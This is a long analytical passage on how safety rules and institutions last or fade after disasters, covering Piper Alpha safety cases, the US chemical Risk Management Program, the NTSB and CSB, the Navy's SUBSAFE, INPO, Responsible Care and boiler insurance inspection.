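The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when an undeniable problem, a workable solution and favourable politics come together. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, applies his idea to past disasters and finds that Chernobyl produced treaties within months largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed. The Soviet Union was a member, and the agency had the nuclear experts and lawyers to draft a treaty. They could start from the voluntary guidelines on accident reporting and emergency help that the agency had published in 1984 and 1985. The newsletter chose well-known cases, which may fit the theory better than obscure ones would.

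In the United States, Congress had likewise argued about oil-spill liability for some fifteen years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. In 1986 it created a fund to pay for spills but did not authorise anyone to spend the money. After the spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which made spillers liable for more of the damage and required double hulls on tankers.

The MINER Act amended a mine safety law that already had its own federal inspectors. Both chambers of Congress had passed different versions of the rail safety bill before the Chatsworth collision killed 25 people. The bill's main requirement was positive train control, a system that brakes a train automatically if the driver misses a signal. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, had been recommending automatic train control since 1970.

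Europe had much less to build on after Seveso, where a chemical plant released a cloud containing dioxin over a town near Milan. The European Community had no common rules on industrial accidents and no inspectors, and its member states had to agree unanimously. The European Commission took three years to propose a directive, and the governments took another three to adopt it.

### The case against hurry

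Critics of fast lawmaking say that frightened legislators pass whatever proposals are already available. The legal scholar Roberta Romano made this argument in 2005 about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed within eight months of the energy company Enron's collapse. She said its governance rules were old proposals that research did not support. The argument applies to every quick case above, because a proposal that is already fifteen years old was not written in response to the accident that gets it passed.

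Positive train control is good evidence for the critics. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that it would cost about twenty times as much as the accidents it would prevent. Congress set a deadline of 2015, then extended it, and the railways finished only in December 2020. The MINER Act required wireless communication between miners and the surface, but no fully wireless system was ready for coal mines by the deadline, so the regulator had to accept partly wired systems.

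Some rules written quickly have worked well. A 2011 study of vessel accidents by Yip, Talley and Jin estimated that double hulls reduced the average size of a spill by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. A slow process also doesn't guarantee a sound or lasting rule. The changes to the Risk Management Program took almost four years to write, and a new administration repealed most of them.

It is better to set the legal duty quickly and settle the technical details later, as the UK did after Piper Alpha. In 1989, while a public inquiry was still hearing evidence, the government required emergency shut-off valves on the pipelines connected to platforms, because gas from those pipelines had fed the fire. It left broader reform until after the inquiry's report.

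### The safety case after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, day-shift workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a loosely fitted metal plate. The night shift did not know this, and when the other pump failed, they started the one with the missing valve. Gas leaked out and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil towards Piper Alpha while it burned. The disaster killed 167 people, two of them rescuers.

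Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the inquiry. His report of November 1990 criticised both the operator, Occidental, and the government's inspectors, one of whom had visited the platform weeks before the fire. He called their inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of safety. The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them.

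Offshore safety moved to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace safety regulator, in 1991. Two years later the government began to require a safety case from every operator. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an installation is safe enough to operate. A company can comply with detailed rules by fitting the valve they specify, but a safety case requires the operator to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident on its own platform, estimate how likely and how bad each one is, and describe the measures against it. The operator must then show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Operating without a case that HSE has accepted is a crime, and the operator has to review the case thoroughly at least every five years.

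No fire or explosion on a British platform has killed on a similar scale since. That is only weak evidence that the regime works, because such disasters were already rare. At 95% confidence, 33 years without one are compatible with a risk as high as almost 9% a year, or one disaster every eleven or twelve years.

Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations, about 40% of the total. It found that the upkeep of safety-critical equipment varied widely and that senior managers were giving it too little priority. All of these installations should have had an accepted safety case, so an accepted case did not guarantee that the equipment it described was well maintained.

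A safety case can also end up confirming what everybody already believes. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. In his 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before the crash, was full of errors. He traced them to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades. NASA's managers made the same mistake with the Shuttle, treating past successful flights as evidence of safety. A safety case is useful only if the people writing it look for reasons the system might be unsafe, and if the reviewer has the time and expertise to reject it.

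### A rule that has not held

The US Risk Management Program requires plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to assess their hazards, run a prevention programme, prepare for emergencies and file a plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress ordered it in 1990, and the EPA issued the main rule in 1996. These core requirements have been in force since 1999, but the additions made after the explosion in West, Texas, have been much less durable.

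On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate, killing 15 people, most of them emergency responders. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety rules that August. According to EPA records, the agency asked for ideas in July 2014, proposed a rule in March 2016 and published the final version on 13 January 2017, a week before Donald Trump took office. The rule did not add ammonium nitrate to the list of chemicals covered by the EPA's risk management programme.

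According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, the 2017 rule would have required some plants to consider safer technologies, hire outside auditors in certain circumstances, practise emergency responses with local authorities and give the public more information. Most of these duties would have begun in 2021 or 2022, but the EPA rescinded or weakened many of them in December 2019, so they never applied. Three weeks before the EPA's decision, an explosion at a chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas, had injured several workers.

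Under President Biden, the EPA restored many of the provisions in March 2024 and added others, such as backup power for equipment that detects leaks. Most were to apply from 10 May 2027. In March 2025, under President Trump, the agency announced it would reconsider the rule, and in February 2026 it proposed to undo much of it. In August, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, said a final rule was expected later in the year. In late September, *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, still described the rollback as a proposal. Until a new rule is final, the 2024 version remains law, and its May 2027 deadlines stand.

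More than thirteen years after West, the US has adopted its main lessons twice, but no plant has yet had to comply with most of them. Both times, the EPA gave companies three years or more to comply, and a new president took office before the deadline. By then, companies had spent little on compliance and had good reason to lobby for repeal. Long deadlines are often fair to companies, which may need years to redesign a process, but here they left the rule vulnerable to repeal.

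The 2019 rule did keep a version of the emergency exercises, and the 2026 proposal keeps them too. They cost far less than redesigning a plant, and local fire services want them.

The case for the rollback has some merit. The rollback would save industry about $235 million to $240 million a year, according to the regulatory agenda on the website of the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal rules. Earthjustice, which opposes the rollback, counts 113 deaths and $6.74 billion in property damage from incidents at covered plants since 2004, or about five deaths and $300 million of damage a year. If avoiding a death is worth $6.5 million, the value used in the study of coal mines, the 2024 provisions would have to prevent roughly 70% of that combined loss for their benefits to equal their cost. This estimate leaves out injuries, evacuations and harm to health, which could change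 the answer. It also leaves out disasters on the scale of Bhopal. The programme exists to prevent them, but a 22-year record is unlikely to include one.

The EPA also argues that some of the requirements lack specific data showing that they reduce accidents. Some provisions have never taken effect, so the plants they would cover could not have produced such data. The best available test would compare accidents in states that already require some plants to review safer technologies, such as New Jersey and California, with accidents elsewhere.

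The proposal would either abolish the outside audits or require them only at plants with two or more reportable accidents in five years, with that requirement expiring after ten years. Earthjustice's count of 2,800 incidents since 2004 comes to about 125 a year, or about one per plant per century across roughly 12,000 covered plants. If all plants were equally dangerous, only about one in 700 would have two accidents within a given five years. Accidents cluster at bad plants, so the true share is higher, but the audits would still reach very few plants, and only after a second accident.

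### Investigators who cannot give orders

Aviation separates finding out why an accident happened from deciding who is to blame. Under an international agreement that covers nearly every country, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines and can fine them, while the NTSB investigates crashes and cannot fine anyone. American law also keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Pilots and engineers therefore have less reason to hide their mistakes, although prosecutors can still bring cases.

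Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1975, partly because the board often has to criticise the Department of Transportation, which it had belonged to. The board can only recommend changes. Its influence comes from keeping a public record of each recommendation until the board is satisfied or gives up. The Department of Transportation has to answer a recommendation within 90 days and give its reasons if it refuses. The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations, and by its own count the recipients have adopted more than 80% of them.

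Positive train control shows both the strength and the limits of this system. The NTSB kept recommending automatic train control for 38 years before Congress required it, so the idea was ready when the Chatsworth collision made lawmakers willing to act. In May 2015 an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. The NTSB concluded that positive train control, which was not yet working there, would have prevented the accident. Congress still extended the deadline for installing it five months after the derailment.

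The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) does the same job for chemical accidents. Congress created it in the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments, and it started work in 1998. It cannot write rules or issue fines. Its staff track each recommendation from the day the board issues it, and the board votes on whether to close it. According to the CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates*, the board had issued 788 recommendations by January 2017 and closed 76% of them. By the summer of 2026, the CSB website listed 1,054 recommendations, of which 927, or 88%, were closed.

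The closure rate overstates how many recommendations were carried out, because some were closed after the recipient rejected them or they no longer applied. A better measure is the category "Closed – Acceptable Action", which the CSB uses when the recipient has finished the work and it meets the board's aims. The overall rate also rises when the board issues fewer recommendations. It issued about 40 a year up to 2017 and fewer than 30 a year since, while it closed about 35 a year.

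The board can do little on its own when a company ignores its recommendations. In April 2021 an explosion at a resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, killed one worker and sent eight others to hospital. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026) reports that the CSB made five recommendations to the company, Yenkin-Majestic, in November 2023 and wrote to it three times. The company had not replied by October 2026, although federal prosecutors had obtained a guilty plea from it the month before on a criminal charge over the explosion.

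The CSB's survival has been in doubt since 2025. The White House proposed no money for it in the 2026 budget. The House of Representatives offered $8.2 million, and the Senate then restored the usual $14 million. The White House again proposed nothing for 2027. Sherwood (2026), in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, counts this as Trump's sixth attempt to defund the board. His administration says an independent agency of this kind is unconstitutional and the CSB duplicates the work of the EPA and the workplace safety regulator. CSB staff reply that no other federal agency investigates chemical disasters.

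On 26 May 2026 a tank of caustic liquid failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 workers. Eight days later a House committee voted to restore the full $14 million for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), according to *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026), from the office of Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, the congresswoman who proposed it. The committee acted because of the accident, which was the kind the CSB exists to prevent. In August, the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Update on Investigation* (2026) reported that the mill's owner had been told in July 2025 that the tank was unfit for service and could fail.

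Besides its budget problems, the CSB has too few board members. The law calls for five, but the board has had two since July 2025, according to AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026). Both took office in early 2022, and their five-year terms end in early 2027. If nobody replaces them, the agency could have no one to vote on its reports, even if it is fully funded.

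### What keeps a rule in force

U.S. law requires federal inspectors to examine every underground coal mine completely at least four times a year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Frequent visits matter because routines start to slip again soon after inspectors leave, as happened at the drug factories. A fixed quota also makes missed inspections easy to count, whereas if the law required only "adequate" inspection, whether the agency had met it would be a matter of opinion. In 2007 the Labor Department's inspector general found that the mine agency had missed required inspections at about one in seven underground coal mines during the previous year.

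Duties on companies last better when they recur. The three-year insurance requirement after Hurricane Sandy expired. The current Seveso directive, by contrast, requires the most hazardous sites to review their safety reports at least every five years and normally to be inspected every year. Governments rewrote the directive in 1996 and 2012 and have amended it after further accidents. Each revision built on a system that already had inspectors, reports and staff to run it.

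A rule is also better protected once companies have paid to comply with it. After shipowners had replaced their single-hulled tankers, repealing the requirement would have saved them little and helped any competitor that had put off the expense. By contrast, nearly all of the cost of the Risk Management Program's additions still lay ahead when opponents fought them. A regulator who wants a rule to outlast the policy window should therefore put at least one substantial duty into force within a year or two, even if the expensive ones must come later. This is an inference from a handful of cases, and a rule that is easy to comply with quickly may achieve little.

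Safety laws usually start to weaken while they are still in force. In the Risk Management Program, public access to information shrank first. In 1999, the year the first plans were due, Congress restricted access to the sections describing how far an accident could reach because it was concerned about making them public, according to an earlier Beveridge & Diamond alert. Vacant seats and missed inspections are other early signs, and neither requires a change in the law.

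A postponed deadline is perhaps the easiest sign of fading attention to spot. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the government had to require response plans for spills of oil and other hazardous substances. The EPA issued the oil rules in 1994 but did not finish the rule for other substances until 2024, after campaigners had sued. In October 2026, the agency moved the deadline for those plans from June 2027 to June 2030 (Carter, 2026, *EPA Spill Rule*). If that date holds, a duty that Congress created because of the Exxon Valdez spill will take effect 41 years after the ship ran aground.

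## Certification, peer review and insurance within an industry

Some of the longest-lasting responses to accidents came from the organisations that had the accidents, with little help from lawmakers. The US Navy still runs the submarine safety programme it began in 1963, and American nuclear utilities still pay for the inspection body they founded in 1979. The American chemical industry wrote its own safety code after Bhopal, but researchers have had trouble finding lasting benefits from it. Insurers, who have to pay when precautions fail, have been sending out inspectors since the 1860s.

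### A certificate for every submarine

On 10 April 1963 the USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarine, sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Spray then shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks. Thresher had about 3,000 such joints. At her last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found 14% below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's joints would have been substandard.

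The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. Its only aim is to ensure that a submarine can keep water out and return to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE staff certify the design, material, fabrication and testing of everything that affects this aim, at delivery and throughout the submarine's life.

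Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning the signed records workers make as they do the work, such as weld forms and test results. Without these records there is no basis for a certificate, no matter who did the work, how good it was, or how many years of safe dives there have been.

Three separate parts of the organisation have to agree before a submarine goes to sea. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the engineering standards, and a safety office runs the audits. They present the evidence together to a senior official, who must also hear any dissenting opinions, and any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved. The programme manager therefore cannot overrule the engineers the way managers did the night before Challenger's launch.

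Certificates can become outdated, so anyone who opens a certified system for repair has to sign for the work and for the testing that restores its certification. The Navy also schedules inspections of critical parts and tracks each one so that none is missed. Auditors examine each submarine after construction or a major overhaul, as well as the organisations that do the work, including contractors, shipyards and the Navy's headquarters. According to DVIDS's *NNSY Auditors Answer the Call to Support the Corporate Special Emphasis Programs*, an auditor of organisations needs at least two years' relevant experience and must have taken part in two audits. Every year, staff have to watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

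Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. In the forty years between the start of SUBSAFE and Sullivan's testimony, it lost one, the USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, killing 99 men. Scorpion did not have a SUBSAFE certificate, and the Navy has never lost a submarine that had one.

At the old rate the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those forty years, but that rate includes the primitive boats of the 1920s. Between the end of the Second World War and April 1963 it lost three, or about seven per forty years. If losses came at random at this lower rate, the chance of losing one or none in forty years would be under 1%. So submarines almost certainly became safer, but SUBSAFE may not be the reason. One of the three losses followed a battery explosion and another a collision, and SUBSAFE was not mainly designed to prevent either.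 The third was Thresher. At a rate of one such loss in 17 years, there would be about a 10% chance of forty years without another even if nothing had changed.

SUBSAFE also decayed. By the mid-1980s auditors were finding discrepancies and SUBSAFE components had failed. A senior review group found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and people had begun to see the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had ordered an evaluation of the whole programme in 1984 and had set up the independent safety office in 1985. This episode is the most useful part of the record for anyone copying the scheme, because the Navy found the decay before it had lost any certified submarine. The review was not purely routine, though, since component failures helped prompt it and the loss of Challenger in January 1986 made it more urgent.

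NASA started studying the Navy's methods in August 2002. The two organisations completed an interim report on 20 December, six weeks before Columbia broke up.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In April and May, utility executives discussed creating a body to help them focus on safety, which they named the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). One of its founders later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation", according to an NRC transcript.

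The utilities had strong reasons to care about one another's plants. Investors had marked down electric utilities in general after the accident, and an accident at another plant could shut down the whole industry. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), quote INPO's founding chairman: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from a reactor accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, the owners of all the other reactors also have to contribute, up to a limit that is currently more than $150 million per reactor. Devanney, a nuclear advocate who is scathing about the federal regulator, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with INPO's creation.

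INPO has about 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). Its teams evaluate every American plant about once every two years. Between visits, plants send in performance data, which INPO uses to sort them into four levels of monitoring. In January 2026 just under 70% of plants were at the lowest level, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030. When evaluators find a serious gap, they document its causes and work with the plant until the gap is closed. INPO also accredits training programmes every six years. Five people make each accreditation decision, and at least three must come from outside the nuclear utilities.

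The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each nuclear plant and shares the grades with the other utilities' chief executives. The executives meet several times a year and must attend when plant evaluations are discussed. Heads of poorly performing plants have to answer for them in front of their peers, according to Claims Journal (2010). Michael Morris, who then ran American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant and was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. The grades also affect the premiums charged by Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own and that covers damage to their plants.

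American plants have improved greatly since then. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990, 88% in 2000, and around 90% or more in most years since. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and now has fewer than one a year. These figures mostly measure reliability, which is related to safety but not the same. The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence of improvement. American reactors have run for roughly 4,400 reactor-years since Three Mile Island, and by the rule of three, that record is compatible with a risk as high as one meltdown in about 1,500 reactor-years, or one every 15 years or so across the present fleet.

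### Who deserves the credit

INPO's effect is hard to isolate because it evaluates every American nuclear plant, which leaves none for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and put more inspectors at the plants. The biggest gains in output came in the 1990s, more than ten years after INPO began, when several companies were buying up plants and competition gave owners a new reason to keep them running. INPO's work may have taken that long to have an effect, or it may have contributed less than people think. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade body NEI, credits the utilities' safety culture, a strong independent regulator, INPO and the regulator's focus on the largest risks.

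Part of INPO's power seems to come from the NRC. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO cannot close a plant, but by 2000 it had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. A chief executive who ignored INPO therefore risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment.

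INPO and the NRC can also miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only its thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years without INPO's evaluators or the NRC's inspectors catching it. The plant stayed shut for two years.

Critics object that INPO keeps its plant evaluations secret. INPO's defenders answer that people speak frankly to evaluators because outsiders will not see the results. But aviation investigators also depend on frank witnesses, and they publish their reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Members of Congress have also worried about how the NRC uses INPO's work. Two of them requested the review behind GAO (1991), an investigation by Congress's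 audit office, because the evaluations could be a useful source for the NRC.

Secrecy may well help INPO get honest answers, and shaming chief executives in private seems to work. But secrecy also prevents independent researchers from testing whether a good grade predicts a safe plant, so the public has to trust a body whose board consists of the chief executives it grades.

This matters more now because the NRC is relying on INPO to justify doing less itself. Ho Nieh, the commission's chair, told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has cited the industry's strong safety culture to defend plans to cut plant inspections. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the commission proposed a broad overhaul of its rules on licensing and oversight.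 If INPO works partly because utilities fear the NRC, a weaker NRC would also weaken INPO, and with it the argument for the cuts.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1988, after public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply following Bhopal. Its members ratified the programme in October 1989. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them, covering subjects such as process safety, pollution and emergency planning. The codes required companies to have certain kinds of programme but not to achieve particular results, so a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper.

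Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association could expel a member but had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and calculated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference between this figure and its actual emissions.

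Responsible Care members started with worse scores than non-members and improved more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but only non-members' progress sped up after 1990. King and Lenox think some dirty firms joined for the cover that membership gave them and then made less effort. When they compared each firm only with itself, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but that method relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. The safest conclusion is that Responsible Care did not speed up members' progress on pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared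 with similar plants outside the programme.

The evidence on accidents is more favourable to the programme. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Its main estimate is that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. If both estimates start from the same accident rate, the smaller one is a reduction of about 15%.

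The larger estimate relies on the assumption that pressure from pollution regulators made firms more likely to join but did not directly affect accidents. That is doubtful, because a company in trouble over its emissions has good reason to maintain its pipes and tanks. The smaller estimate comes from matching, which cannot account for unrecorded differences between firms. Responsible Care probably reduced accidents in its early years, but the size of the reduction is unknown.

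The reduction seems not to have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, used a similar method on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference in accidents between members and non-members. They suggest that the rest of the industry may have caught up. Members may also have lost some of their extra care as the memory of Bhopal faded, and comparing the two groups doesn't show which explanation is right.

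### What outside certification changed

Outsiders doubted Responsible Care from early on. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 plants in the programme with nine questions about policies that members had promised to make public. Only about one in ten answered them all. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but these did not check whether the company complied with regulations. When the campaigners repeated their survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were able and willing to share the required information.

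In June 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and all members had to complete a first round by the end of 2007. Certificates last three years. Andrew King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme.

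Researchers could test the new rule by comparing members with non-members before and after 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did this for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. An earlier version of the pollution study was apparently more favourable, since Li and colleagues cited it in 2014 as evidence that members cut pollution by more after certification began.

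Serious accidents are rare enough that a modest benefit could have not shown up in either the accident study or its earlier draft. But the results suggest that outside checking is not enough by itself. The auditors certify a management system, so a company can pass with good procedures and bad results. A company that fails can lose its membership but keep its plants running.

### Shared blame, and what happens when it shrinks

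To measure how much one chemical company's accident hurt the others, Barnett and King tracked the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents that killed or injured someone between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care it cost them about 1.1%, and afterwards the loss was negligible.

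This was a success, at least for shareholders. The reduction came from accidents at member companies, which did less damage to the rest of the industry once the programme existed. Barnett and King suggest that members had become better at reassuring the public, through plant tours before an accident and a coordinated response after one. They also checked whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal, and found that the number of days since the disaster explained nothing further.

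Shared losses had been the industry's reason for acting. If a safety scheme reduces those losses mainly through better communication, it also reduces the pressure on companies to make their plants safer. Nuclear utilities can't avoid shared losses through better communication, because the law would make them pay for a serious accident at another plant whatever the public thought of it.

### Insurers as inspectors

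In the 1860s, American steam boilers exploded about once every four days. In 1865 a boiler explosion destroyed the steamboat Sultana on the Mississippi, killing over 1,800 people. A group of businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, concluded that explosions were preventable. In 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which combined better standards, regular inspection and insurance, according to Carrier Management (2023). The insurance encouraged owners to accept the inspections.

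Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* gives the results of a boiler insurer's inspections during one February in its early years. Without waiting for an explosion, inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects. Of these, 26 were dangerous, or about one for every 13 boilers.

Inspections can save an insurer money. If an explosion would cost it $10 million and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, a $2,000 inspection that halves that chance saves $5,000 a year in expected claims. The insurer can also refuse cover to an owner who won't make repairs. But it can only inspect its own customers, and it focuses on the losses it would have to pay for. In 1905, nearly forty years after the Hartford company began, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state soon made its own boiler rules.

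Boiler inspection became much harder to avoid once the law required it. Most American states now require regular inspections, and insurers' own engineers carry out many of them, usually at no extra charge, according to Cincinnati Financial. The government keeps the results and issues the certificate, so a customer who switches to a cheaper insurer still needs the inspection.

Where the insurer sets the safety conditions by itself, falling premiums can remove a company's incentive to meet them. Suppose a plant pays $1 million a year for insurance, with a 15% discount if it fixes whatever the inspector finds, and the repairs cost $120,000 a year. The discount is worth $150,000, which more than covers the repairs. If competition pushes the full price down to $700,000, the discount is worth only $105,000 and no longer covers them. A rival insurer may also offer the same cover without an inspection.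 Prices often fall because new capital has entered the market, as reinsurance prices did after Hurricane Ian, so the incentive can disappear even though the plant is no less dangerous.

Rising insurance prices don't always help either. After Bhopal, some insurers refused to cover anything connected with chemicals, including operations that posed no hazard to the public. Insurance gives a company little reason to become safer if its insurer treats every company alike.

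The nuclear mutual has some protection against both problems. Its customers own it, so it has no outside shareholders pushing it to relax its standards to win business, and INPO's evaluations help it tell good plants from bad ones. Devanney thinks an American plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. This arrangement depends on utilities staying in the mutual, and on the mutual continuing to reward good INPO grades when years without large losses make it look overfunded.

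### What the lasting schemes have in common

| | SUBSAFE | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | Responsible Care since 2005 | Boiler inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Check that recurs without an accident** | At each major overhaul, with scheduled inspections and audits | About every two years, with continuous data | Yearly self-assessment | Every three years | On a legal timetable |
| **Power to stop work** | Any of three offices | None, but the regulator can | None | None | State can withhold a certificate |
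| **Verification from outside** | Separate Navy offices | Other utilities' staff and INPO's own | Company peers, from 1996 | Independent auditors | Insurer's or state's inspector |
| **Cost of others' failures** | Shared within one navy | Shared liability, insurance and reputation | Share prices, for a time | Mostly reputation | Shared through premiums |
| **Record** | No certified submarine lost | Large gains in reliability | Possible early fall in accidents, none in pollution | No detectable added benefit | Found many dangerous defects |

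The schemes with the better records have a recurring check that somebody can enforce. A recurring check restores attention on a timetable, whereas a scheme that relies on accidents to renew it will be weakest after a long quiet period. Enforcement matters because people can easily ignore a warning when work is behind schedule. The tests on Thresher's joints, for example, were meant to fit around the submarine's schedule. The case for outside verification is weaker than it looks, because researchers detected no improvement after Responsible Care added it, though it may still be necessary alongside a power to refuse.

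This evidence doesn't prove what caused the results, because three main schemes are too few to separate the effects of four features, and the successful schemes have other advantages. The Navy is a single organisation with military discipline, and it owns every submarine it certifies. The nuclear industry had few companies, and they competed little when INPO began. These schemes are also famous because people judged them to have worked or failed, so the list would miss any that had the same four features and faded quietly.

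After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, a presidential commission recommended that the oil industry create a body like the nuclear industry's INPO to police itself, as a supplement to government regulation, according to Morse, in *BP Deepwater Horizon*. The industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 inside the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbies for the industry. Oil companies do not insure one another against accidents as nuclear utilities do, so the center started without the arrangement that made every utility care about the safety of the others' worst plants.

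New reactor companies may soon provide a better test. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, though another hoped to join this year. Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. If some of these companies run reactors outside INPO, researchers could for the first time compare American plants with and without it. The comparison would be rough, because the reactors differ and the companies that join may already have been more careful.

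## Keeping lessons alive inside a company

An accident investigation usually ends with a list of things to fix. The company then has to fix them, stop people from undoing the fixes later, and teach the lesson to staff who weren't there. It can do all this without a new law, but each job tends to lapse in a different way.

### Checking that the fixes happen

After the explosion at its Texas City refinery in March 2005, BP agreed with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to find and correct the refinery's hazards. The deadline was 22 September 2009, according to an OSHA timeline. The US Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations* reports that a 2009 inspection found improvements but also led to 270 notices of failure to correct hazards. BP paid $50.6 million to settle those notices in 2010. It also agreed to allocate $500 million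 to safety at the refinery, let independent experts monitor its work and report progress every quarter. By July 2012, OSHA inspections had confirmed that BP had corrected every item in the notices.

BP did not finish the work in four years under the first agreement, but finished it in two years under the second. The quarterly reports can't be the only reason, because BP was also under far more pressure by then. The Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded four months before the second settlement. Outsiders were also involved under the first agreement, when a consultant reported on the refinery's relief valves in December 2008, but the second set regular dates on which BP had to show outsiders its progress.

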